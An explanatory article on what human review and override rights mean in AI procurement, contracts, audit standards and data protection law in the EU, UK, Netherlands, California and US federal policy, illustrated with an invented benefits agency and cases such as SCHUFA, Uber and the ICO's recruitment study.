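# Human review and override rights in AI procurement contracts and audit standards

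## What human review means when an AI system is bought

Human review means that a person examines an individual output of an AI system and can change the result. Public bodies and companies that use AI to help decide who gets a benefit or a job interview often promise human review, and vendors often tell their customers to carry it out. It is one part of human oversight, the wider set of arrangements by which people monitor, correct and stop an AI system. Both terms appear in statutes, tender documents, contracts and audit reports, but their meanings vary between documents. The human may be an official who decides every case or someone who looks at a dashboard once a week.

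Suppose a benefits agency buys a tool that recommends approving or refusing claims. It produces 1,800 recommendations a day, and six reviewers employed by the agency can confirm or change each one before the claimant hears anything. The agency is invented, but it has real counterparts. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes an algorithm that Poland's job centres used from 2014 to 2019. It sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got, and the centres' advisers had the authority to overrule it.

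### Who is involved

| Party | What they usually see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor, the company that supplies the tool | The model, its test results, the design of the reviewer's screen | The tool itself |
| Buyer, here the agency | Its own case files, outcomes and complaints; of the tool's workings, only what the vendor discloses | Whether to use the tool, how many reviewers to employ, what targets they work to |
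| Reviewer | The claim, and whatever the screen shows about the recommendation | The result in a single case |
| Affected person, here the claimant | The decision and any explanation that comes with it | Nothing directly, but they may ask for a review, complain or appeal |
| Auditor | The records and staff to which the audited organisation gives access | Nothing directly, but they report faults and may refuse a certificate |

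The EU's AI Act calls the first two the "provider" and the "deployer". Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. An agency that commissioned a tool and ran it under its own name could be both.

Commercial secrecy can limit what a buyer sees. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled on South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. The manufacturer would not release the details needed to test the system for bias. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London Councils, recounts that the court thought the refusal perhaps understandable but held that the secrecy did not enable a public authority to meet its own equality duty.

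Reviewers depend on everyone above them in the table. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for designing oversight, argues that a person can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have the control to take it. The vendor's screen largely determines what the agency's reviewers can understand, and the agency sets their permissions and how much time they have. The AI Act divides oversight between provider and deployer in a similar way for systems it classes as high-risk, including tools for deciding on public benefits. Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must identify oversight measures before sale, then build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do some of each.

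### When the review happens

At the benefits agency, a person looks at every recommendation before it takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call someone in that position a gate, because the process cannot produce a decision without them. They call a person who can step in while the process otherwise runs by itself a switch. A software setting can determine which role a reviewer has. The reviewer is a gate if a refusal waits for their sign-off, but a switch if it goes out at five o'clock unless they object. In the second case, a reviewer who has fallen behind has in effect agreed to everything left in the queue. A buyer who reads "human review of all decisions" in a tender needs to find out which arrangement the vendor has built.

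The two positions are usually called "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". In the Australian Government's *Key terms* for AI, the person in the loop reviews inputs and outputs and makes the final decision, while the person on the loop supervises a system that operates autonomously. Being in the loop does not guarantee much of a check. Baum and Laux point out that someone who must click "approve" on every case, but does so without judgement, is necessary to the process but does not oversee it. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, distinguishes "ceremonial" sign-off from substantive review of the evidence and reasoning, and cites repeated warnings that overloaded reviewers lapse from substantive review into ceremonial sign-off.

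Review can also happen after a decision, at the affected person's request. Under UK data protection law, people subject to significant decisions that a system makes by itself can obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The agency could let the tool decide alone and keep its six reviewers for disputed claims. That would help only claimants who know they can ask, and nobody would dispute a payment made in error. Shoosmiths adds that it is still unsettled whether such a request entitles someone to a fresh decision by a person, or whether the organisation may rerun the automated process with settings that a person has checked.

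Where volumes are high, some organisations check only a sample. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), part of its policy on AI use, says sampling may be enough for repetitive work such as turning scanned pages into text. Sampling protects people less well when the outputs are decisions about them. The Supervisor's staff note that reviewers look at the sample after the decisions have taken effect, and that errors in the unsampled cases may go unnoticed. They recommend checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. In some settings, the agency could hold back a day's decisions until its reviewers had finished with the sample, so that they could stop the bad ones they found.

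Finally, someone can monitor the whole system and have the power to suspend it. This catches problems that are not visible in a single file, such as a rising refusal rate for one group of claimants. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital where a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient, while a clinical lead suspends the tool for a whole category of scans and informs the vendor. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a safe halt. Suspending the benefits tool would protect later claimants, but it would not reopen refusals the agency had already sent.

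An organisation can combine several of these, but adding overseers does not necessarily increase oversight. Gaube and colleagues analysed a hiring system with two formally designated overseers and found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

### Whose staff do the reviewing

A vendor might offer to do the reviewing itself, with its own employees or a subcontractor's. The agency could still tell claimants that a person checks every recommendation. But that person might see the tool's output without the rest of the claimant's file, would answer to a manager outside the agency, and would normally have no legal power to award a benefit. UK public law also limits how far an authority may delegate its statutory powers. Outsourced reviewers can also face poor working conditions. The Supervisor's staff give the example of social media companies, which often use subcontractors to check what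 automated filters flag. The subcontractors' workers have seconds to judge each item, often without counselling for the violent material they see.

The law firm Shoosmiths concludes from EU cases on credit scoring that organisations cannot escape the rules on automated decisions by arguing that a third party handled the technical part. It advises that an organisation making decisions with another company's tool must accept responsibility for compliance.

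A vendor's "human in the loop" may even refer to people who never see a claim. Baum and Laux note that computer scientists use the phrase both for annotators who label training examples and for a manager who can overrule a hiring recommendation. Labelling may improve the tool, but it doesn't give claimants a human review of their cases.

### Override, escalation and automation bias

An override is a reviewer's decision to disregard, change or reverse an AI output. At the agency, a reviewer overrides the tool by approving a claim that it recommended refusing. Article 14 lists nearly the same actions and adds the choice not to use the system in a particular situation. Reviewers who have the authority to override are not always free to use it. In Poland, according to the Supervisor's staff, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

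Escalation means passing a case or a system fault to someone with more authority, under set triggers and time limits. A reviewer might send a difficult claim to a senior caseworker, but a fault in the tool needs to reach someone who can suspend the tool or get the vendor to repair it. If a reviewer notices that the tool misreads one type of payslip and only corrects the claim in front of them, the next reviewer will meet the same mistake. *LAAF* lists triggers, named parties and response times as the minimum content of an escalation pathway.

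Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and experiments have found it even in experienced radiologists. Even diligent people can defer to a system because it seems to know more than they do, or because they fear the consequences of wrongly overruling it. The Supervisor's staff argue that a decision is in effect automated if the reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The AI Act names the bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, object that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. The objection applies to the benefits agency, where the buyer sets the workload.

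### What checklists, contracts, standards and certificates do

A procurement checklist is a set of questions or requirements that a buyer works through before signing a contract. The AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points*, for instance, tells organisations to establish escalation paths and override procedures for critical decisions, and to document oversight requirements in the system design or procurement papers. Only the buyer's own management can insist on a checklist unless a law or government policy makes it compulsory. The buyer can enforce a vendor's answers much more easily once they are part of the contract.

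The contract sets out what the vendor and the buyer owe each other, and either can sue the other for breaking it. It is particularly important in the UK because, as Shoosmiths notes, no statute there makes AI suppliers disclose the information public bodies need to meet their own transparency duties, so buyers have to obtain it through contract terms. The claimant is not a party to the contract and ordinarily cannot enforce it. Claimants have to rely on public law, appeal rights, and data protection law, which lets them complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, and seek compensation for damage.

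An audit standard is a published list of requirements that an auditor compares with an organisation's practice. The one that AI vendors cite is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to run its AI. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) helps write such standards but does not certify anyone against them.

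A separate certification body issues the certificate under its own name and is responsible for it, as ISO explains. That body can withdraw the certificate if the organisation stops meeting the standard. An accreditation body checks the certifiers' competence, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), sets extra requirements for those who certify AI management systems. A buyer can gain its own remedy by making certification a term of the contract. More and more organisations do so, according to the *Certification Body Accreditation* page of UKAS, the UK's accreditation body.

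AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells customers that its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers its own AI management process for a listed set of services, and that customers do not become certified by using them. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts the standard's focus on organisational practices with the AI Act's focus on individual systems. The benefits agency could learn something from such a certificate about how its vendor is run, but the certificate would be no evidence that the agency's six reviewers catch wrong refusals.

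### Why organisations claim human review

Reviewers catch errors, and some buyers want them only for that reason. But claiming that people review a system's output also has uses that do not depend on how well they check it.

One reason to include human review is legal. EU and UK data protection law puts extra conditions on significant decisions based solely on automated processing, which the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* guidance equates with having no "meaningful" human involvement. Adding a person can take a decision outside those conditions, which Shoosmiths describes as an incentive. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 weakens that incentive by confining the strictest limits to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, but the right to human intervention still applies to other significant decisions that are solely automated. Organisations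 can also misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO found that many employers with automated recruitment are probably taking such decisions, as the technology-law society SCL reports in *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*.

Human review also reassures people. A claimant who learns that an officer checked the refusal will tend to assume the officer would have noticed a mistake. The Supervisor's staff warn that buyers make the same assumption, which can let flawed systems keep running under an appearance of human control. Their example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records between 2016 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments. Employees were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but by the staff's account, many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

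Human review also affects liability. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A vendor whose terms make the customer responsible for checking outputs has a defence when one proves wrong, and the customer can point to the employee who approved it. Oregon's guidance explicitly asks reviewers to accept blame. Before releasing an output, a reviewer should be able to say honestly that if it is wrong, "it's on me". Oregon gives this test in an example of low-risk internal work and asks for more detailed safeguards where the risk is higher. The test seems sensible for an official checking a single memo. But a reviewer at the benefits agency controls neither the tool nor the length of the queue. Asking that reviewer to make the same declaration would come close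 to what Gaube and colleagues consider the most critical failure of badly designed oversight, which is making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

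## When human involvement counts as review in law

EU and UK data protection law puts extra conditions on automated decisions, but these do not apply when a person takes a meaningful part in deciding. Whether the benefits agency must meet them therefore depends largely on what its six reviewers do before a claimant hears the result.

### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent, but it must have safeguards in all three cases. According to *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mills & Reeve,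 two of these exceptions require that the person be able to contest the decision with a human being.

Article 22 does not define "solely". Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, a decision falls outside the article if a person reviews the machine's recommendation and takes account of other factors in making the final decision. Sourcepoint's *California CPPA adopts final ADMT regulations as Netherlands issues human intervention guidance* summarises the guidelines and notes that a token gesture is not enough. This is stricter than a literal reading, under which any human involvement would take a decision outside the article.

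The UK inherited Article 22 and has now replaced it with Article 22A. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu (2026) in *Automated decision-making*. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The UK statute now contains the word "meaningful", which in the EU comes from guidance.

Two other conditions must hold before the UK rules apply, and the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), gives examples of both. First, the system must make a decision about a person. A lettings platform that evaluates would-be tenants on their payment behaviour and landlord ratings does this, but a checkout that rejects certain payment cards only applies a rule that someone at the business chose. Second, the decision must have a legal effect or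 a similarly significant one. Refusing a public benefit or issuing a fine has a legal effect, and automatically refusing online credit has a similarly significant effect. Recommending a film usually has neither. The ICO says an organisation that cannot confidently separate the people it seriously affects from everyone else should protect them all.

The benefits tool plainly meets both conditions, which leaves only the reviewers' part in question.

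### The ICO's five criteria

The ICO published the draft on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO indicated that final guidance would follow in the summer. The ICO said it would withdraw the older version once the new one was final. A buyer who wants to copy the criteria into a contract should first check whether the wording has changed. The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which will probably not take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, so it will carry more weight than guidance.

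The ICO's draft has five criteria, including that the reviewer should assess the decision when the review can still affect the outcome. The reviewer should also be able to influence the outcome and have the discretion and authority to change the decision. The ICO lists influence and authority separately without explaining the difference. One plausible reading is that a reviewer whose objections go to a supervisor has some influence but no authority. Discretion is different from authority. Advisers in Poland's job centres had formal authority to overrule the algorithm, but those whose managers prohibited it had no discretion to use that authority.

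The fourth criterion is competence. The reviewer should have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* describes this as a change of emphasis, with more weight on the reviewer's capacity. The criterion is hard to meet when an organisation has bought its tool from a vendor. If the vendor never mentions that the tool is unreliable on handwritten payslips, the organisation cannot train its reviewers to look for those errors.

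Finally, the reviewer should consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision. A reviewer whose screen shows only "refuse" and a percentage could not do this.

Reviewers should apply these criteria, which the ICO describes as non-exhaustive, every time they make a decision about a person. Ad hoc spot-checks are therefore not sufficient, because the unchecked cases have no meaningful human involvement. The same reasoning would apply to a carefully planned sample. If the agency's reviewers carefully studied 90 of the day's 1,800 recommendations, the other 1,710 claimants would still get their decision from a machine. Holding back all the day's letters until the sample was finished would not change their legal position.

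A person also has to be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while it can still be changed. Typing in the data does not count, and neither does designing the system, since designers finish their work long before anyone makes a claim. The ICO also gives the example of a bank that sets credit limits automatically and has a person look at a case only if the customer challenges the outcome. It treats those decisions as lacking meaningful human involvement.

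For the benefits agency, the draft would probably work out like this:

| How the agency arranges its review | Likely position under the ICO's draft |
|---|---|
| A reviewer considers every recommendation, with the claim file, before the claimant hears anything | Outside the rules on automated decisions, provided the reviewer meets the criteria |
| Refusals go out at five o'clock unless a reviewer objects | Solely automated for every claim that no reviewer has considered by then |
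| Reviewers check a sample | Solely automated for the claims outside the sample |
| A reviewer looks at a case only if the claimant disputes it | Solely automated, with the later review as a safeguard |
| Staff configure the tool or enter data but do not see individual results | Solely automated |

The ICO wants organisations to record what part a person played in the decision, and its audit toolkit also covers human review. A log entry with a name and a time would prove that someone clicked, but it would be little help in establishing whether that person had the authority, training or case file needed to review the decision.

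In one of the ICO's examples of adequate involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. This is an easy case because the manager can read the times and judge for herself whether they justify a warning. Many tools that organisations buy are harder to check, particularly those that profile people. The ICO acknowledges that profiling is often complex, which makes it difficult for reviewers to explain or challenge an outcome, and it tells organisations to consider how much their decisions rely on profiling. The draft leaves open what happens when a reviewer has good training and full authority but still cannot tell why a claimant scored badly.

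### The Dutch tool and California's definition

The Dutch data protection authority consulted on the same question a year earlier. Its draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on guidelines, scientific literature, some court decisions and its staff's experience. The final version, published in July 2025, gives organisations questions and examples for designing a review step, grouped under people, technology and design, process, and governance. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice, links to an English version.

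Like the ICO's criteria, the Dutch tool covers what reviewers know and whether they have genuine authority to override, but it puts more emphasis on their working conditions. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out in announcing the tool, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome of a decision. The summary in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* includes manageable workloads, screens that prevent automation bias, and monitoring of override rates (the share of outputs that reviewers change). None of the ICO's five criteria mentions workload. That gap matters for the benefits agency, where six reviewers share 1,800 recommendations, or 300 each. In a day of seven and a half hours, a reviewer would have ninety seconds per claim.

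Digital Policy Alert describes all this as what the guidance "requires", which is probably too strong, since the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls the document practical help. Its summary of the consultation responses, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), reports that several organisations asked about the document's legal status, what counts as a "decision", and when a decision significantly affects somebody. The final tool does not answer the last two questions, though the authority promised further work on when a person is "significantly affected".

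California's privacy regulator defined human involvement in binding regulations on automated decision-making technology, adopted in July 2025. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Under the version that California approved in September 2025, businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

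That is close to the ICO's position on knowledge, information and authority. California's definition has no separate warning about spot-checks, but a case nobody looked at would presumably fail it anyway. A vendor selling the same hiring tool in London, Amsterdam and San Francisco could design one review screen for all three, but it could not guarantee that any customer would pay for enough reviewers.

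### When the score is already the decision

A person's sign-off may not count as human review if the machine's output has in effect settled the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had turned down an applicant after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. According to a letter to the Dutch Senate, Eerste Kamer (2025), this applies even when a human makes the final decision. The judgment does not bind UK courts, because it came after Brexit, but they may take account of it.

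So a vendor can be taking decisions even if its contract gives the customer the final say. SCHUFA, however, held the records and produced the scores itself, which not every vendor does. If the benefits agency runs a tool on its own files and the vendor follows the agency's instructions, the decision would more naturally be the agency's own. Either way, the agency's reviewers cannot rely on their formal power to decide if in practice they follow the score.

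Austria's Supreme Administrative Court followed this reasoning within weeks. The country's employment service had developed an algorithm that sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work, though advisers could depart from the result. The court held that the advisers' final say did not by itself put the system outside Article 22, and that the answer depended on how far the score determined how the service treated a jobseeker. It sent the case back to a lower court.

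Not every score is a decision. Automated risk selection uses software to pick out people for closer examination. Two Dutch state secretaries told parliament that, in the data protection authority's view, it falls outside Article 22 if any effects follow only after a person has meaningfully handled the case (Van Marum and Struycken, 2025).

Both a court and a regulator have considered human involvement in Uber's decisions about drivers. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had examined the cases, but the court concluded that their involvement had amounted to little more than a symbolic act.

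The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems had temporarily blocked drivers on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, refers in *Automated decisions* (2026) to the "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

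Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company's policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The regulators' finding and Uber's reply may both be true, because a company can block an account automatically and then offer a review to any driver who complains. The driver earns nothing through the app in the meantime, which is why the authority treated even the temporary blocks as significant. The same objection would apply to a benefits agency that stopped payments automatically and reviewed the cases a week later.

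Some organisations seem not to know whether their decisions count as fully automated. In October 2026 the Dutch authority published the results of an inquiry into 29 debt collection agencies, which use algorithms and AI to estimate the chance of recovering a debt. According to ANP's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus*, the authority saw a real possibility that agencies were unknowingly taking prohibited, fully automated decisions. Metronieuws' *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) reports that some decisions did turn out to be fully automated. It also reports the authority as saying that a computer may never decide by itself, which overlooks the three exceptions in Article 22. The agencies' trade body agreed that decisions with substantial consequences need human assessment, but said it could not judge whether the sample reflected its members' practice.

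### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO's study of recruitment, published in March 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on how employers apply the test. More than 30 employers took part voluntarily, according to SCL. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* gives the number as 30 and places the conversations between March 2025 and January 2026.

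The employers used tools that score each candidate's suitability or "fit", based on written applications, skills tests and similar material. Most thought the tools only supported their decisions. Hiring managers had to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and manually select candidates for the next stage. Employers argued that this was meaningful human involvement.

The ICO disagreed, and gave its reasons in the report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence suggesting that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. For these candidates, managers were rubber-stamping the score or, in some cases, not intervening at all.

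In one case study, the tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and was trained to review all the scores. In practice, she concentrates on the greens, may review some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the red rejections are solely automated decisions.

The employer in this case has got a lot right. The manager has the information, the authority and at least some training, and she goes through every name. A policy document describing this process would satisfy most buyers. Yet she gives a real review only to the candidates the tool marks green, so if it has wrongly marked a good candidate red, she is unlikely to find out.

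An average review time can hide differences in how carefully cases are checked. Suppose the manager has 100 candidates and spends fifteen minutes on each of the 20 greens and three seconds on each of the other 80. Her average is about three minutes per candidate, which seems reasonable for a first sift. Similarly, the benefits agency might check large payments carefully, because mistakes there would cost it money, but quickly confirm refusals, which are the decisions its claimants most need someone to check.

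The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who goes through all the scores and profiles, including the candidates' answers, considers other material such as CVs, and then decides whether to progress or reject each person. The recruiter's involvement counts as review, but having managers or psychologists choose the features the tool rewards does not, for the same reason that designing any other system does not.

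The study's few dozen volunteers are not a representative sample of British employers, and the chapter does not give the share of candidates whom managers rejected without a proper look. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than average, so practice elsewhere could be worse. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals said they automated rejections entirely. Zinc sells to recruiters, so its figure deserves some caution, but it suggests that the problem extends beyond the employers the ICO met.

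The ICO now expects employers either to make sure that someone meaningfully reviews each decision about each candidate, or to accept that the decisions are automated and apply the legal safeguards. Whichever option they choose, it wants them to look for bias themselves, including through monthly reviews, as Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* (2026) reports. The ICO also expects companies that develop automated recruitment tools to reconsider how they design and market them with regard to human involvement. A buyer could reasonably ask a vendor what it has changed since.

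### The cost of a demanding test

The obvious objection is that people buy these tools to save labour, and a rule that someone must properly consider every case takes much of that saving away. The ICO itself says that automated recruitment necessarily has less human involvement, because its purpose is to reduce human work. At ten minutes a claim, the benefits agency would need 40 reviewers instead of six, and it might reasonably question whether the tool was worth paying for.

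Training adds to the cost. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft guidance, includes what organisations would spend on becoming familiar with that guidance. Some reviewers may never meet the standard, however much their employer spends. Organisations told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that reviewers can hardly follow some algorithms.

A demanding test could also encourage pretence. An employer with 5,000 applicants and two recruiters will not read every application properly. If the law treats any decision without real review as unlawful, the employer has a strong incentive to describe a quick glance as review. Relaxing the test would remove the pretence only by counting the glance as review, and the red candidates would be no better off.

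The UK has responded by keeping the test for human involvement demanding while making it easier to automate decisions without it. Under the EU rules, an organisation that wants to automate a significant decision needs a contract, a law or explicit consent. The law firm Mills & Reeve explains that UK organisations can now also rely on their own legitimate interests, if they tell people about the decisions and let them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The firm adds that this does not mean Uber's process would have been legal in the UK.

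UK organisations still face limits on which decisions they may automate. If a decision relies even partly on special category data, such as health information, the organisation needs either the person's explicit consent, or a contract or law together with a recognised reason of substantial public interest. It also cannot automate a decision on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes Parliament has approved in advance, for which organisations don't have to do the usual weighing of people's interests. The agency would therefore have much less freedom to automate decisions about a disability benefit that depends on medical evidence than about a benefit that depends only on income.

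Where the law allows a decision to be automated, doing so openly has some advantages. A rejected candidate who knows that software made the decision can ask for a person to look at it, while one who has read that "our hiring team reviews every application" may not think to ask. Reviewers would also have more time for each case. If one in twenty of the agency's 1,800 daily claimants asked for human intervention, each reviewer would have fifteen cases and half an hour for each, which is enough to read a file. The other 1,710 would get no review, including some whom the tool had wrongly refused and who did not feel able to argue.

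## What procurement rules and checklists ask before a contract is signed

The tool's default settings and the information on its screen partly determine whether the benefits agency's reviewers can meet the legal test. The agency has the best chance of getting either changed while several vendors are still competing for the contract.

### How a question enters a purchase

A public buyer usually starts by classifying the tool's risk, based on what it will help decide and whom a mistake would hurt. The buyer then invites vendors to bid by publishing a request for proposals, which includes the scoring method. Vendors send in proposals and often fill in a questionnaire about their product. A panel scores the replies, and the leading vendor may run a small trial, or pilot, on the buyer's own cases.

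A question about human review can be dropped or have no effect at any of these steps. If the agency classifies the tool as low-risk because a person signs off each claim, it may never send vendors the harder questions. If the answer carries no marks, a poor review screen won't lower a vendor's score. Public buyers generally have to score bids on criteria they published in advance, so a panel that discovers during a demonstration that unreviewed refusals go out at five o'clock may be unable to mark the vendor down.

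The City of San José in California gives its procurement officers a short checklist for deciding whether a product counts as AI. One question is "Does the technology augment or replace human decision-making?" A simple "yes" is enough there, because it helps the city decide whether its AI rules apply. The same answer is much less useful when the question is "Does a human review all decisions?", because the buyer may not ask anything further.

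### The rules for US federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run, issued two memoranda on AI on 3 April 2025. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, covers how they buy it.

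M-25-21 puts its main safeguards on "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six things:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
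- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive or classified information

A use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight" of the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the safeguards just by having a human reviewer. OMB also lists purposes that it presumes to be high-impact, including deciding applications for critical federal benefits. If the benefits agency were a US federal body, its tool would be presumed high-impact. To rebut the presumption, an official must explain in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer why the output is not a principal basis for the decision.

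M-25-22 says it uses the definition in M-25-21, but it changes "a principal basis" to "the primary basis". That is narrower, because a decision can have more than one principal basis. The purchasing team first classifies the system under M-25-22, but it would be wise to use the wording in M-25-21, where OMB sets out the definition in full.

Several of the minimum practices OMB requires for high-impact uses concern the people who operate the system or are affected by it. Operators need periodic training specific to the system, and the agency must assess how well they interpret and act on its output. Human oversight must be "suitable for high-impact use cases", and where practicable the system needs a fail-safe. Affected people must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". OMB does not define "suitable", set a minimum time per case or specify who may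 override an output, so an agency could meet the requirement on paper while giving reviewers ninety seconds per claim.

The other practices include an impact assessment and testing before deployment. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. An agency without access to the vendor's code must still test the system, for instance by sending it queries and observing its outputs.

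The minimum practices have two exemptions. A small, short pilot can go ahead without them if the Chief AI Officer certifies it, though the agency must still apply them where practicable. The Chief AI Officer can also waive a practice after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it and recertify it every year. Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers and of decisions that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact.

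M-25-22 applies these ideas to the stages of a purchase. According to the OECD, it covers contracts that agencies put out to bid on or after 30 September 2025 and older contracts renewed after that date. A team with varied expertise first judges whether the system is likely to have high-impact uses. If so, the agency tells bidders in the solicitation where practicable. The agency must also tell bidders what documentation they will have to supply, and should request enough to complete the impact assessment. Before choosing a vendor, it must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable".

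For high-impact uses, the contract must ensure compliance with the minimum practices and let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. The agency must choose its own test data, which must closely resemble real cases and should not be visible to the vendor. OMB also encourages agencies to require a return to the previous version if an update performs badly.

These terms would help the benefits agency find out how often the tool wrongly recommends a refusal, but not necessarily how often the agency's reviewers notice the error. Neither memo explicitly calls for testing the tool and its reviewers together, although an agency could do so by putting known errors in the review queue.

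### Later orders and the hiring memo

Later federal documents have added to these rules without replacing them. In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* required agencies buying large language models to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary "card" describing the model, system or data, user guidance, and a way to report bad outputs. The memo mainly concerns accuracy and political neutrality, but a card that lists a model's known risks would also help an agency train its reviewers. The General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, has since adopted its own AI contract clause, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

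The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, issued the most important later document on human review. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), dated 27 August, encourages agencies to use more AI in hiring and advises them on when those uses are high-impact. In OPM's view, an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. The official's own judgement then justifies the decision. OPM adds that M-25-21 prevails over this guidance where they conflict.

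OPM's test depends on what officials do in practice. If they "ratify AI outputs without independent review of the underlying record", the agency must treat the use as high-impact, even if a review step formally exists. The same applies if an official rejects an applicant and records reasons that merely restate the AI's. The ICO takes a similar position on British recruiters who only glance at the candidates a tool has marked red.

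An agency that decides its reviewers are independent no longer has to follow the minimum practices, which include training and assessing those reviewers. If it is wrong, it has removed some of the checks that might have exposed the mistake. OPM partly addresses this by telling agencies to sample cases for accuracy. Its model form also commits the agency to revisit its decision if tests or audits show that the review is not working as documented. For scoring tools, however, OPM would let an official check how a score came about "in summary form", which could mean very little checking when there are thousands of applicants.

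### How agencies have classified their systems

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI systems or stop using them. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. It reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact systems in use and had taken four others out of use or moved them back to an earlier stage. The State Department's inventory gave no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

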